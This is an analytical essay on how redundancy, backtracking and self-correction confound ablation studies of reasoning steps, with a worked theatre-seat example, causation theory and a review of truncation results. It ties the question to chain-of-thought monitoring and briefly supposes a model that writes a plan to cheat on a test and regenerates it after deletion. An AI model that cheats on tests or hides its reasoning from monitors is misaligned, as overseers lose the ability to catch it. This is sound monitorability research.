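# Redundancy, backtracking and self-correction as confounds for ablation studies of reasoning steps

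## Why an unchanged answer does not show that a reasoning step was idle

In an ablation study of reasoning steps, a researcher removes or alters one piece of the text that a language model writes before it answers a question, then checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the piece had some influence. If it doesn't, the piece may still have contributed to the answer in the original run, and often did. Models that reason at length also repeat themselves, check their results and correct their mistakes, so they can reach the same answer even after a step they had used is removed or altered.

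### How a model writes and rereads its reasoning

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). Each token takes one forward pass, meaning one run of the text so far through the layers of the network. The model appends the new token and starts again on the slightly longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the procedure as

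Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where S₀ is the user's question, Sₖ is the text after k new tokens, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". Nothing else passes from one cycle to the next. Working systems do keep a cache of intermediate values to save time, but the cache holds only what the model could compute again from the text.

Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. It makes sense for them to write intermediate results on the board, but they can also do several sums in their head within ten seconds and write down only the last, so the board need not show everything. An ablation is like wiping one result off the board. The person may then find a copy elsewhere on the board or work the result out again from the problem, which is still there.

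A model's *chain of thought*, or *trace*, is the text it writes between the question and the final answer. Ordinary language models write one if a user asks them to think step by step. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long one before it answers. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), the reinforcement learning stage of that training rewards the final answer without directly supervising the trace, which takes whatever form helps the model reach that answer. The paper describes the trace as a working memory because a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier systems, cannot fit a long enough series of dependent computations into one forward pass and has to carry it out through the text.

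Reasoning traces have become much longer. In Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, an assistant model prompted to think step by step wrote four sentences on average. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, counted an average of 144 for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on hard mathematics problems. In one of their traces, the model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculates that five digits at four bits each make 20. It then converts the number to decimal, gets 419,430, and from that derives 19 bits. After finding that the two answers disagree, it checks the decimal value and the binary conversion, then finds the error in its first approach, which had counted leading zeros. This is an example of *backtracking*, where a model abandons or revisits an earlier step or approach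 within the trace. The value 419,430 first appears at sentence 32, and the model confirms it at sentence 59, so deleting sentence 32 alone leaves the value later in the trace.

### Steps, ablations and why people care

A *step* is whatever unit a study removes or edits. Lanham et al. and Bogdan et al. both use the sentence. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan et al. (2026) split the trace at paragraph breaks and before any sentence that opens with a word such as "So", "Wait" or "Alternatively", then merge pieces shorter than 12 words into the piece before. The choice of unit affects the result because deleting a paragraph-sized step may remove both a sum and its check, while deleting a sentence-sized step will often leave the check behind.

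*Ablation* means removing, replacing or blocking one part of a system to see what changes in the output. Researchers also ablate individual components inside networks, and there too, other components often compensate, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes. Ablating a step in a trace gives a *null result* when the answer does not measurably change. Models sample their text at random, so careful studies compare distributions of answers over many *rollouts*, each of which is one sampled continuation from a given point to a final answer. Null results are common in deletion tests, where most single steps turn out to be dispensable.

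Some researchers conclude from such tests that much written reasoning is for show. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call steps with minimal causal effect on the answer "decorative" and report many of them in frontier models. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, use "epiphenomenal" for steps that come after the model has settled on an answer and do not change that answer's probability. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) infers from step removal that some models' reasoning is decorative. It also considers the objection that parallel routes to the answer hide a step's effect, but rejects it for those models.

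The same tests matter for monitoring. Korbak and colleagues hope that an automated monitor reading the trace can catch a model's intent to misbehave. One measurement they propose is perturbing a trace to see whether the output changes, and they suggest that a low rate of change could indicate "confabulated or performative" reasoning. The question has become more pressing. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, relay OpenAI's disclosure that its GPT-6 Astra model is substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessors, and that it can complete a much larger set of tasks without one. Anyone who treats every null result as a sign of idleness will dismiss some traces that do carry the reasoning, while always assuming redundancy will mean trusting some that don't.

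### One trace and five ways for its answer to survive

Take an invented question. A theatre has 14 rows of 12 seats, and 38 of the seats are broken. How many seats can people use? A model writes:

1. Okay, a question about a theatre.
2. I need the total number of seats, and then I take away the broken ones.
3. 14 rows of 12 seats make 168 seats.
4. 168 − 38 = 130.
5. Let me check the total another way.
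6. 14 × 10 = 140 and 14 × 2 = 28, which add up to 168.
7. The totals agree, so people can use 130 seats.
8. The answer is 130.

Assume that in this run the model had no value for the total until it wrote step 3, and that it used the 168 from step 3 to write step 4. Any null result for step 3 is then misleading, and there are five ways to get one.

Suppose a researcher deletes step 3, leaves everything else in place and asks for the answer. The number 168 still appears in step 4, and 130 appears in steps 4, 7 and 8, so the model only has to copy it. This is a *surviving result*, meaning that the removed step's result remains in later text that the model wrote while the step was still there. Step 4 contains the right number because of step 3, but now that the number is there, deleting step 3 doesn't change the answer.

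A more thorough researcher also removes steps 4, 7 and 8, so that no copy of the first 168 or of the 130 remains. Step 6 still arrives at 168, from 14 × 10 and 14 × 2, and a model that reads it can do the subtraction. Step 6 is an *independent derivation*, a second route to the same result elsewhere in the trace. It is hard to tell how independent it was, because the model wrote this check with the first 168 in view and may have made its result agree, and the wording would look the same either way.

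*Regeneration* requires a different experiment, in which the researcher cuts the trace after step 2 and lets the model continue writing. Step 2 ends with the need for the total, so the model will most likely write next that 14 rows of 12 seats make 168. This restores the removed content, and the final answer then comes from a trace that is no longer ablated. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Thought Branches* that reasoning models often regenerate key ideas after an edit, sometimes later in the trace.

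Instead of deleting step 3, the researcher can corrupt it to read "14 rows of 12 seats make 158 seats", cut the trace there, and let the model continue. The model writes 158 − 38 = 120. It then runs its usual check, gets 168, and adds, "Wait, I wrote 158 earlier, which is wrong. So 130." This is an *explicit correction*. The 120 shows that the corrupted step had its full effect on the reasoning for a sentence or two, but a researcher who records only final answers would miss this.

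The last possibility is *silent recovery*, where the model reaches the right answer after a damaged step without any written repair. After the same corrupted step, the model might write "168 − 38 = 130" without mentioning the 158, or answer 130 when the researcher demands an answer straight after the 158. The question is still in the model's input, and 14 × 12 may be easy enough to work out internally.

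Silent recovery is the hardest of the five to interpret, because two different histories can lead to the same answer, 130. In one, the model already had the product internally and never relied on step 3, so the step was idle. In the other, which is assumed here, the model read the number from step 3 in the original run and computes the product afresh only when the written number is missing or conflicts with the question. Silent recovery can also overlap with regeneration. If the model writes "14 × 12 = 168" again without mentioning the 158, it has both regenerated the removed content and recovered without a repair. A study that classifies such continuations needs a rule for this case.

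Deleting step 1, "Okay, a question about a theatre," also leaves the answer at 130. Here the null result is right, because no later step restates step 1 and the model had nothing to derive again or repair. Yet steps 1 and 3 look identical in a table of answers. To tell them apart, the researcher would also have to remove everything that can replace step 3: every copy of 168, the second derivation, and the model's ability to redo the sum, whether in writing or silently. Deleting step 3 would then change the answer, while deleting step 1 still would not.

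Zhai and colleagues distinguish whether the model generated a step in vain from whether it still needs that step to reach the correct answer, and they state that their measure of redundancy answers the second question. Jia and Mu (2026) are less careful in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They corrupt a step, let the model continue, and reason that if it recovers the correct answer, the written chain did not causally determine the output. That fairly describes the edited run of the theatre trace, where the answer did not follow the incorrect 158. But the edited run does not show what role the 168 played in the original run.

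### The choices every study makes

Each of these experiments combines three decisions, and the combination fixes which of the five routes stay open.

A researcher can delete the step, corrupt it or replace it with a different one. Deletion leaves no false statement behind, so the model rarely makes an explicit correction. Corruption gives the model something to contradict, but if the answer comes out as 120, the researcher knows that the model used the 158. Replacement lies between the two, and much depends on the new step. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) uses an incompatible alternative, which invites correction much as an error does. Macar and colleagues warn about *off-policy* text, which the model would not plausibly have written at that point. They found that models often ignore such insertions or quickly overwrite them, so an unchanged answer may reflect the oddness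 of the edit. An *on-policy* replacement, which the model could plausibly have written, avoids some of this problem.

If the researcher removes a step but keeps the text after it, any copies of the step's result in that text remain, as does any later check by another method. Cutting the later text as well removes them.

Finally, the researcher has to obtain an answer. One way is to force it immediately by appending a phrase such as "The final result is" and reading what follows. The model then has no room to write, which rules out regeneration and explicit correction. However, forcing can miss the importance of a step whose effect comes later. Step 2 of the theatre trace is a plan, and an answer forced directly after it may be no better than one forced directly before it, because the plan helps only once the model carries it out. Bogdan and colleagues point to this in their binary-digits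 trace, where forced answers miss the importance of the sentence in which the model turns to the decimal conversion, while full rollouts from that sentence show a sharp rise in accuracy. Such a null result comes from measuring too early rather than from any of the five routes.

The alternative is to let the model continue reasoning before it answers. Jia and Mu argue that continuing directly from the corrupted step is better than showing the model the full edited trace and asking for the answer in a new turn, because in a new turn the model can rederive everything from the question. Continuing directly may make this less likely, but it cannot rule it out, because the model still has the question in its context as it generates each token.

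The table applies the main combinations to step 3.

| What happens to step 3 | Later text | Answer | Routes left open | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Keep | Force at once | Surviving result, independent derivation, silent recovery | Zhai and colleagues, in their test of single deletions |
| End the trace just before it | Cut | Force at once | Silent recovery | Lanham and colleagues, in their truncation test |
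| Corrupt it | Cut | Force at once | Silent recovery | Zhao and colleagues |
| Delete it | Cut | Let the model write on | Regeneration, independent derivation, silent recovery | Bogdan and colleagues |
| Corrupt it | Cut | Let the model write on | Explicit correction, regeneration, independent derivation, silent recovery | Lanham and colleagues, in their test with added mistakes; Jia and Mu |

The entries depend on the step's position in the trace. If a researcher tests step 6 by cutting the trace and forcing an answer, step 3 remains above the cut and contains the same 168, so independent derivation becomes possible in those rows too. To limit regeneration, Macar and colleagues resample the continuation until the removed content stays out. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, first remove any step that states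 the answer outright or is enough by itself to produce it. This removes the most obvious surviving results, though an intermediate value like the 168 can remain.

Silent recovery appears in every row. The usual precaution is to pick problems that the model cannot solve without writing. Nikankin and colleagues keep a question only if the model gets it wrong in at least four of five attempts when it must answer without reasoning. This filter applies to whole problems. A model that fails to produce 130 in one go may still be able to calculate 14 × 12 without writing out the work, and a test of step 3 depends on whether it can do that multiplication.

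## What removing a cause can and cannot reveal: the theory

Deleting a step to see whether the answer changes is an old test of causation. In 1748 David Hume defined a cause as something without which its effect would never have existed, and lawyers still ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, built a theory on this idea. When two events c and e both happened, e *causally depends* on c if e would not have happened without c. In an ablation study, c is the model writing a particular step, and e is the answer it then gave.

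Lewis thought that dependence was sufficient for causation but not necessary, because an effect might have come about in another way if its cause had been missing. His 1973 analysis also assumed a deterministic world, which doesn't fit randomly sampled text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives his later version for chancy events, in which e depends on c if, without c, the chance of e would have been much lower than it actually was. Rollouts with and without the step give estimates of both chances.

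### Overdetermination

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. If either match is enough to burn the whole forest down, the forest still burns when one is removed, so testing the matches one at a time identifies neither as a cause. This is *overdetermination*, in which an outcome has several causes that are each sufficient to produce it. *Leave-one-out* scoring, which rates each item by the change in outcome when that item alone is removed, would give both matches a score of zero. If the fire had needed both matches, removing either would have saved the forest, and both would have received the full score.

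In the theatre trace, the figure 130 appears in steps 4 and 7, before the model writes step 8. If the model uses both copies but either would be enough, deleting the figure from only one step leaves step 8 unchanged. Deleting both would at least force the model to redo the subtraction.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies the point to the internal components of neural networks. In his example, two neurons feed a third, and either one alone drives it almost to its maximum response. Silencing one therefore makes little difference, and a search that silences one neuron at a time would discard both. He concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination of this kind in a large language model. When several components contribute to the same output, their effects usually add up, and each remains measurable. Full redundancy is more likely in written results,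 since a model that can read the number 130 in one sentence gains little from reading it again in another.

### Preemption

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, assassins A and B both aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him. B sees A pull the trigger and holds his fire, but he would have shot if A had not. The death therefore doesn't depend on what A did, although A caused it. This is a case of *preemption*, in which one cause produces the outcome but a backup would have produced it if the first had been absent.

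Regeneration has the same structure. Step 3 of the theatre trace corresponds to A's shot, and the rewritten total corresponds to B's. In overdetermination, both causes operate in the original run, and a careful reader can often find both in the text. A preempted backup does nothing in the original run and appears only after someone removes the main cause.

Mueller classes the backup components found in neural networks as preemption. He writes that ablating components one at a time would find the main cause and miss the backup. This is right when the backup makes up for only part of the loss. When the backup makes up for all of the loss, removing the main cause changes nothing either, as with the assassins.

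Lewis handled this case with a *causal chain*. A's bullet in flight depends on A having taken aim. The death depends on that bullet, because B has already held his fire by the time it is in the air. Each link passes the test, so A is a cause. This works less well for a trace, because the model can recompute as long as it can still write. If a researcher removes step 4 as well, the model can return to the question and do both sums again, so the answer might not depend on step 4 either.

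Halpern and Pearl discuss a case with the same difficulty, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock is still on its way at that moment and would have broken the bottle anyway, so no chain of dependences runs from Suzy's throw to the broken bottle, even though she broke it. The check in step 6 resembles Billy's rock because it arrives at 168 after step 4 has used that number.

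Self-correction causes a different problem for chains. In a story that Mueller repeats from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have lived if there had been no boulder. The same can happen in a theatre trace if the model itself writes 158 by mistake, notices, corrects it and answers 130. The correction depends on the mistake and the right answer depends on the correction, but the answer would also have been right without the mistake. Lewis required causation to pass along chains, so he would have had to count the mistake as a cause of the right answer. Mueller recommends reading each link in a causal map as a claim about only the items it connects directly. Anyone who maps which sentence influenced which in a long trace should do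 the same, because deleting the correction alone may ruin the answer even if deleting it together with the mistake would leave the answer right.

### Holding the backup still

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, deals with Suzy and Billy by allowing the test to hold some other facts as they actually were. Let X = x be the candidate cause and φ the outcome. Then X = x is an *actual cause* of φ if both really happened, if X contains nothing superfluous, and if there is some set W of other variables, with actual values w, for which

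[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

In words, the outcome does not occur when X is changed to some other value x′ and W keeps its actual value. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. No choice of W makes Billy's throw a cause. In the forest example, where either match alone would start the fire, the cause is the pair of matches, and each match is part of that cause, because both must change to prevent the fire.

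In the theatre trace, we should hold fixed the fact that step 4 did not get its total from a recalculation. If we remove step 3 and block every recalculation, the 130 no longer follows, so step 3 is an actual cause of the answer. Deletion studies that keep the later text are like removing Suzy's throw but leaving her rock in the air, because they hold fixed step 4 itself, through which step 3 had its effect.

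Halpern and Pearl conclude from the case that an investigator who wants to argue that one candidate rather than another was the actual cause needs a variable whose value would depend on which one it was. In a murder trial, this might be the side on which the bullet entered. A table of final answers contains no such variable, but the 120 that follows a corrupted 158 can serve as one for the edited run.

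Whether a step counts as a cause also depends on the choice of variables. The same trace can be described with a variable for "step 3 states the total" or one for "the total appears somewhere in the text". If the total also appears elsewhere, removing step 3 changes only the first variable. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that judgements of actual causation are subjective in this way. Halpern and Pearl consider it a virtue, because it turns a dispute about causes into one about which description fits the purpose.

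Philosophers still disagree about how to define actual causation. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the family of definitions by Halpern and Pearl by far the most influential, and counts dozens of papers that try to improve on it. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the strategy counterfactual accounts use to solve overdetermination and preemption gives wrong results in other standard cases. Halpern himself discusses an awkward case in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival even though it only counteracted poison that would not have been added without it. Something similar could happen in a reasoning trace if announcing a final check made a model more likely to make an arithmetic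 error, which the check then caught. If we held the error fixed, the announcement would count as a cause of the right answer.

### Three questions that one deletion seems to answer

Researchers often take a single ablation to answer all of the following:

- Does this sentence, at this position, matter to the answer?
- Does its content matter, wherever in the trace it appears?
- Did this computation produce the answer in the run that actually happened?

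The table gives the answers for three steps of the theatre trace. As before, it assumes that step 4 took its total from step 3. It also assumes that the model cannot multiply 14 by 12 without writing.

| | Step 1, "Okay, a question about a theatre" | Step 3, the first 168 | Step 6, the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer change if this sentence goes? | No | No | No |
| Does it change if the content goes everywhere? | No | Yes | Yes |
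| Did this step supply the total in the original run? | No | Yes | No |

Deleting one sentence fills in only the top row. Even a perfect experiment for the middle row cannot distinguish step 3 from step 6, because both contain the 168 and the experiment removes both.

The bottom row concerns what happened in the original run. Halpern separates *type causality*, as in "smoking causes lung cancer", from *actual causality*, as in one man's smoking having caused his own cancer. Halpern and Pearl similarly distinguish asking prospectively whether something could make a difference from asking retrospectively whether it did. Rollouts are prospective. A hundred fresh continuations show what the model tends to do from a given point, but none of them is the original run. If the model could multiply 14 by 12 silently, "Yes" in the middle row would become "No" for both steps, while the bottom row could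 stay the same.

### How much regeneration hides

For regeneration, a short calculation gives the size of the gap between the first two questions. Let a be the model's accuracy when the content is in the trace, and let D be the accuracy it loses when the content is absent throughout. A researcher removes the content and lets the model continue. With probability r the model writes the content again and its accuracy returns to a. With probability 1 − r the content stays away and accuracy is a − D. Average accuracy after the removal is therefore

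r·a + (1 − r)(a − D) = a − (1 − r)D

and the drop that the researcher measures is (1 − r)D. Regeneration masks the fraction r of the true cost.

Suppose accuracy is 0.9 with the content and 0.3 without it, so D is 0.60, and suppose the model restores the content nine times in ten. Accuracy after removal is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. The measured drop is 0.06, a tenth of the true effect.

A drop of 0.06 is hard to see. With 100 rollouts in each arm, the number that Bogdan and colleagues use, the standard error of the difference is

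√(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.84 × 0.16/100) ≈ 0.047

At the usual 5% level, a difference has to reach about 0.093 to be significant. The experiment would detect this effect about one time in four and otherwise give a null result for content that adds 60 points of accuracy. Detecting it four times in five would take about 490 rollouts per arm, or about 40,000 if the content returned 99% of the time.

More rollouts don't help if the researcher also sets a minimum effect size. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) call a step consequential only if it shifts the chance of the final answer by more than 0.1. They measure this shift by the step's *advantage* (a term from reinforcement learning), which is the chance of reaching the answer with the step in place minus the chance when the model continues freely from just before it. Free continuations include those in which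 the model writes the same content anyway, so under the assumptions above the advantage is exactly (1 − r)D. The step worth 0.60 therefore falls below the threshold however precisely anyone measures it.

Dividing the measured drop by 1 − r recovers D in principle, but it also magnifies the error, giving 0.60 with a standard error of 0.47. A better method is to compare the original arm with only the rollouts in which the removed content did not return. About ten of the hundred qualify, and they give an estimate of 0.60 with a standard error of about 0.15. Bogdan and colleagues use a similar method, keeping only rollouts whose replacement sentence differs in meaning from the original. Du and colleagues object that the comparison becomes very noisy when the model is nearly deterministic. At a return rate of 99%, only one rollout in a hundred would be usable.

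The formula assumes that regenerated content is as good as the original. If accuracy with the regenerated version is a′, the measured drop becomes r(a − a′) + (1 − r)D. In the example, a slightly worse version, with a′ = 0.8, gives a measured drop of 0.15, and dividing that by 0.1 would give an impossible true drop of 1.5. If the regenerated version is better than the original, with a′ = 0.97, the measured drop is −0.003, which completely hides the true drop of 0.60.

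It also assumes that regeneration is independent of whatever else makes a run succeed. Suppose half the continuations take a good approach to the problem and half a poor one. With the content, the good half succeeds every time and the poor half 80% of the time. Without it, the rates are 60% and zero. The averages are 0.9 and 0.3, as before. If the content always returns in the good half and returns 80% of the time in the poor half, r is still 0.9, but the measured drop is 0.08. If it returns 80% of the time in the good half and always in the poor half, the drop is 0.04. In general, the measured drop is (1 − r)D minus the covariance between the chance that the content returns and the amount its absence lowers the success rate. The measured drop is therefore smaller when the content returns mostly in the runs where its absence would do the most harm.

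This kind of dependence biases the filtered comparison more. If the content always returns in the good half, the rollouts without it all come from the poor half and all fail, so the estimated drop in success rate is 0.9 instead of 0.6. If the return rates of the two halves are swapped, the estimate is 0.3.

Other routes of recovery affect different terms in the formula. If the result survives the removal, r = 1, since the content is present every time. Silent recovery instead reduces D, and correcting for r can't undo that. The return rate also doesn't measure importance by itself. A model may open nearly every answer with "Okay, a question about a theatre", giving an r close to 1 and a D of zero. Macar and colleagues' resilience measure, which counts how many removals it takes before content stays away, therefore needs to be paired with a measure of effect.

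### Confound or finding

Bogdan and colleagues treat regeneration as a fault in the measurement. They argue that if the sentence sampled in place of the original means the same thing, the comparison reveals little about whether the original was important. They therefore filter out such replacements.

Du and colleagues take the opposite view. They consider a model that is evaluating a logical expression and would reach the right answer from any point in its reasoning. A step that works out part of the expression is logically necessary, and the answer might have been wrong if the model had written something substantively different there. The step still has zero advantage, because the model would almost certainly have written it or an equivalent. "This is not a flaw," they write, since the outcome was just as predictable before the step.

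They are right for some purposes. Someone who wants to shorten a trace, or to reward the steps that turned a doubtful attempt into a success, needs to know whether a particular sentence made a difference where it occurred. Du and colleagues show two self-checking sentences from one geometry solution. Both begin with "Alternatively" and raise the possibility of an error. One left the chance of the model's final answer unchanged, while the other led the model to get a sign wrong in the position of a point and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. A researcher can learn something real from a measure that separates such similar sentences, including from the first sentence's near-zero score.

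Their measure is also informative when something outside the trace fixes the outcome. They gave a small reasoning model questions about who was in the wrong in personal disputes, with and without a hint in the prompt. The share of responses containing at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. In one example, the chance of the final answer was close to 1 throughout, regardless of what the model wrote next.

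A null result for a sentence does not by itself justify a claim about the reasoning. Du and colleagues give two explanations for low advantage, which the score cannot distinguish. Either the outcome is overdetermined or the model says nothing useful. They also report that switching on thinking mode in a 1.7-billion-parameter model raised from 24% to 61% the share of responses that had a high chance of a correct answer throughout. They conclude that thinking ensures more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But the rollouts behind those figures include all the reasoning that follows the starting point. A high chance at the start shows that the model reaches the answer reliably, and it may do so by writing the same indispensable lines every time. A researcher would have to remove those lines to show that the model had solved the problem before writing them.

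The misses are also unlikely to be random. Mueller argues that overlooking a few causes is not always acceptable, because networks may encode some kinds of things more redundantly than others. Restating and checking are most useful for results that later steps depend on. If a reasoning model restates and checks those results most, deleting one step at a time will tend to miss the steps that matter most. Mueller recommends both removing a component's activity where it was present and adding it where it was absent. In a trace, adding would mean supplying the 168 to runs that lack it and seeing whether accuracy rises. Researchers can also remove steps in groups, and can score the results with Shapley values or probabilities of necessity and sufficiency.

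For anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, whether a sentence's content affects the model's behavior usually matters more than whether that particular sentence does. Suppose a model writes down a plan to cheat on a test, and when a researcher deletes the sentence, the model writes the plan again nine times in ten and cheats. Deleting the sentence has almost no measurable effect. But if the model rarely cheats when the plan stays out of the text, it needs to write the plan somewhere, and a monitor can catch it there. In that case, it would be wrong to read the null result as a sign of performative reasoning.

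## Deleting steps and cutting traces short

In the simplest ablations, a researcher deletes a step from a finished trace, or cuts everything after some point, and makes the model answer immediately. The model can't regenerate the missing text or write out a correction, so an unchanged answer has to come from the remaining text or from reasoning about the question that the model doesn't write down. Much of the evidence that reasoning traces are largely dispensable comes from these tests.

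### The tests of 2023

Lanham and colleagues introduced four tests that researchers still use. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ranging from school science (ARC and OpenBookQA) to algebra (AQuA) and logic puzzles (LogiQA). The model wrote 100 traces for each question. The researchers then asked it in a new message for the single most likely answer and read the probability of each option from its next-token predictions.

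| Test | What happens to the trace | Does the model write more reasoning? | Suspicion that the test checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | The researchers cut it after each sentence in turn, and also before the first | No | The model had settled on its answer before it wrote |
| Adding mistakes | A second model puts an error into one sentence, and everything after it goes | Yes | The same |
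| Paraphrasing | A language model rewords the opening without seeing the question, and the rest goes | Yes | The wording carries hidden information |
| Filler tokens | A row of dots replaces the whole trace | No | The extra computation helps, whatever the text says |

Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy over answering directly, and reworded traces did about as well as the originals. Lanham and colleagues concluded that neither extra computation alone nor information hidden in the wording explains why reasoning helps.

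Early answering gave more mixed results. The trace changed the model's final answer less than 10% of the time on the two ARC sets and OpenBookQA, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA. To compare the sets, the researchers plotted how often a shortened trace gave the same answer as the full one, then measured the area above the curve, which is zero if the answer never changes. This area ranged from 0.02 on ARC's easy questions to 0.44 on AQuA. They took a low area as a sign of *post-hoc* reasoning, which the model writes after its conclusion is already guaranteed.

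On the easy ARC questions the model scored 96% without a trace and 96% with one. It plainly didn't need the text. Whether it used the text when the text was there is harder to say, and the test with mistakes suggests that it sometimes did. On all eight sets the area was larger for added mistakes than for early answering: 0.07 against 0.02 on the easy ARC questions, and 0.21 against 0.12 on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. A model that ignored its trace would not follow an error in it. (Some of the difference may come from resampling, since a fresh continuation can reach a different answer even when nobody has changed the text.)

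The model's reliance on the trace also did not match the gain in accuracy from reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy on LogiQA by only one point, yet LogiQA had the second-largest area in both tests. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely ending for a short passage, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points and still changed many answers.

Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes by measuring how often a model's answer with a full trace differed from its answer with no trace. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, answers changed less often as models grew and as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

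The measurement doesn't fully support that wording. A larger model can do more of the sum in a single pass, so it gets more answers right without a trace, even if it relies on its trace just as much as a smaller model does when it has one. Lanham and colleagues had predicted the trend largely for this reason. They also acknowledged that they couldn't independently observe the model's internal reasoning, and that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful.

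Some later work drops these cautions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a version of the filler test that replaces the whole trace with a single "..." and counts the trace as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. The original tests are also still in use. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), for example, runs all four to compare reasoning in different languages.

### How much a reasoning model can do without

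The 2023 traces were about four sentences long. Zhai and colleagues applied the truncation test to reasoning models, whose traces run to dozens of steps. They gave four models 60 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 150 competition problems from MATH-500, and sampled three traces per problem from each model. Of the 2,520 traces, 1,880 ended in a correct answer, and they measured redundancy only on those.

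For a trace of N steps on a problem x, let π(r₁:ₖ, x) be the answer the model π gives when the researcher ends its thinking after step k, and let a* be the correct answer. Then

k* = min{k ∈ {1, …, N} : π(r₁:ₖ, x) = a*}

ρ = 1 − k*/N

k* is the length of the shortest opening of the trace that yields the right answer, and ρ is the share of the trace after it. Zhai and colleagues forced each answer by ending the model's thinking and leaving it only an answer box to fill in. They repeated the procedure with an outside judge, GPT-4o mini, which is not a reasoning model. They gave it the problem and the same partial trace, and told it to rely only on the reasoning provided.

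In a separate test they deleted single steps from the finished trace, and called a step critical if the answer then changed.

| Model | Problems | Mean steps | Median k* | ρ, model answers | ρ, judge answers | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 12.0 | 1 | 77.8% | 58.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 21.3 | 2 | 69.0% | 58.2% | 8.3% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 23.0 | 1 | 92.5% | 59.7% | 3.0% |
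| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 46.1 | 1 | 91.0% | 60.2% | 0.1% |
| R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 5.5 | 1 | 67.5% | 34.1% | 4.4% |
| R1-Distill-7B | MATH-500 | 32.4 | 5 | 61.3% | 52.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K | 16.4 | 1 | 90.6% | 33.5% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 61.6 | 1 | 90.9% | 31.0% | 0.2% |

On average, the models could do without the last 61 to 93% of their trace, and at most 8.9% of single steps were critical. Redundancy fell on harder problems. DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 1.6 steps on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 19.0 on the hardest, where ρ was still 59%. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. When Zhai and colleagues varied the rule for merging short steps, they got a ρ of about 76% for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 every time and said this matched the reported value, but their main table has 69%.

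### What a one-step opening shows

In six of the eight rows, at least half of the traces needed only their first step. On GSM8K, Qwen3's average k* was 1.1, so at most about 15% of its traces can have needed more than one step. The definition of k* starts at 1, and Zhai and colleagues don't report how often the model is right with no steps, which is where Lanham and colleagues began their curves.

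Without it, a k* of 1 is ambiguous. The first step may contain most of the solution, as in one 86-step DeepSeek-R1 trace about the domain of a logarithm. The opening step works out the domain, and the remaining 85 derive it again from other angles or consider which base the logarithm has. Alternatively, the first step may contribute very little because the model can solve the problem from the question alone.

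The theatre trace shows how little ρ can reveal about the original run. It has eight steps, and the first only identifies the topic as a theatre. If the model can work out 14 × 12 − 38 silently, it answers 130 straight after step 1, and ρ is 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%. If it can subtract silently but not multiply, it needs step 3, and ρ is 62.5%. In both cases, the model may have used the 168 from step 3 when it wrote step 4 in the original run. The two scores differ only because of what the model can compute silently when its trace is cut short.

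When k* is 1, ρ equals 1 − 1/N and depends only on the length of the trace. A model that can answer after one step scores 80% if it writes five steps and 95% if it writes twenty. Zhai and colleagues argue that length does not confound ρ, but ρ measures only length for at least half of the traces in six of their eight rows. The definition also does not require the answer to stay correct. If a forced answer is correct after step 1, wrong after step 2 and correct again at the end, k* is still 1.

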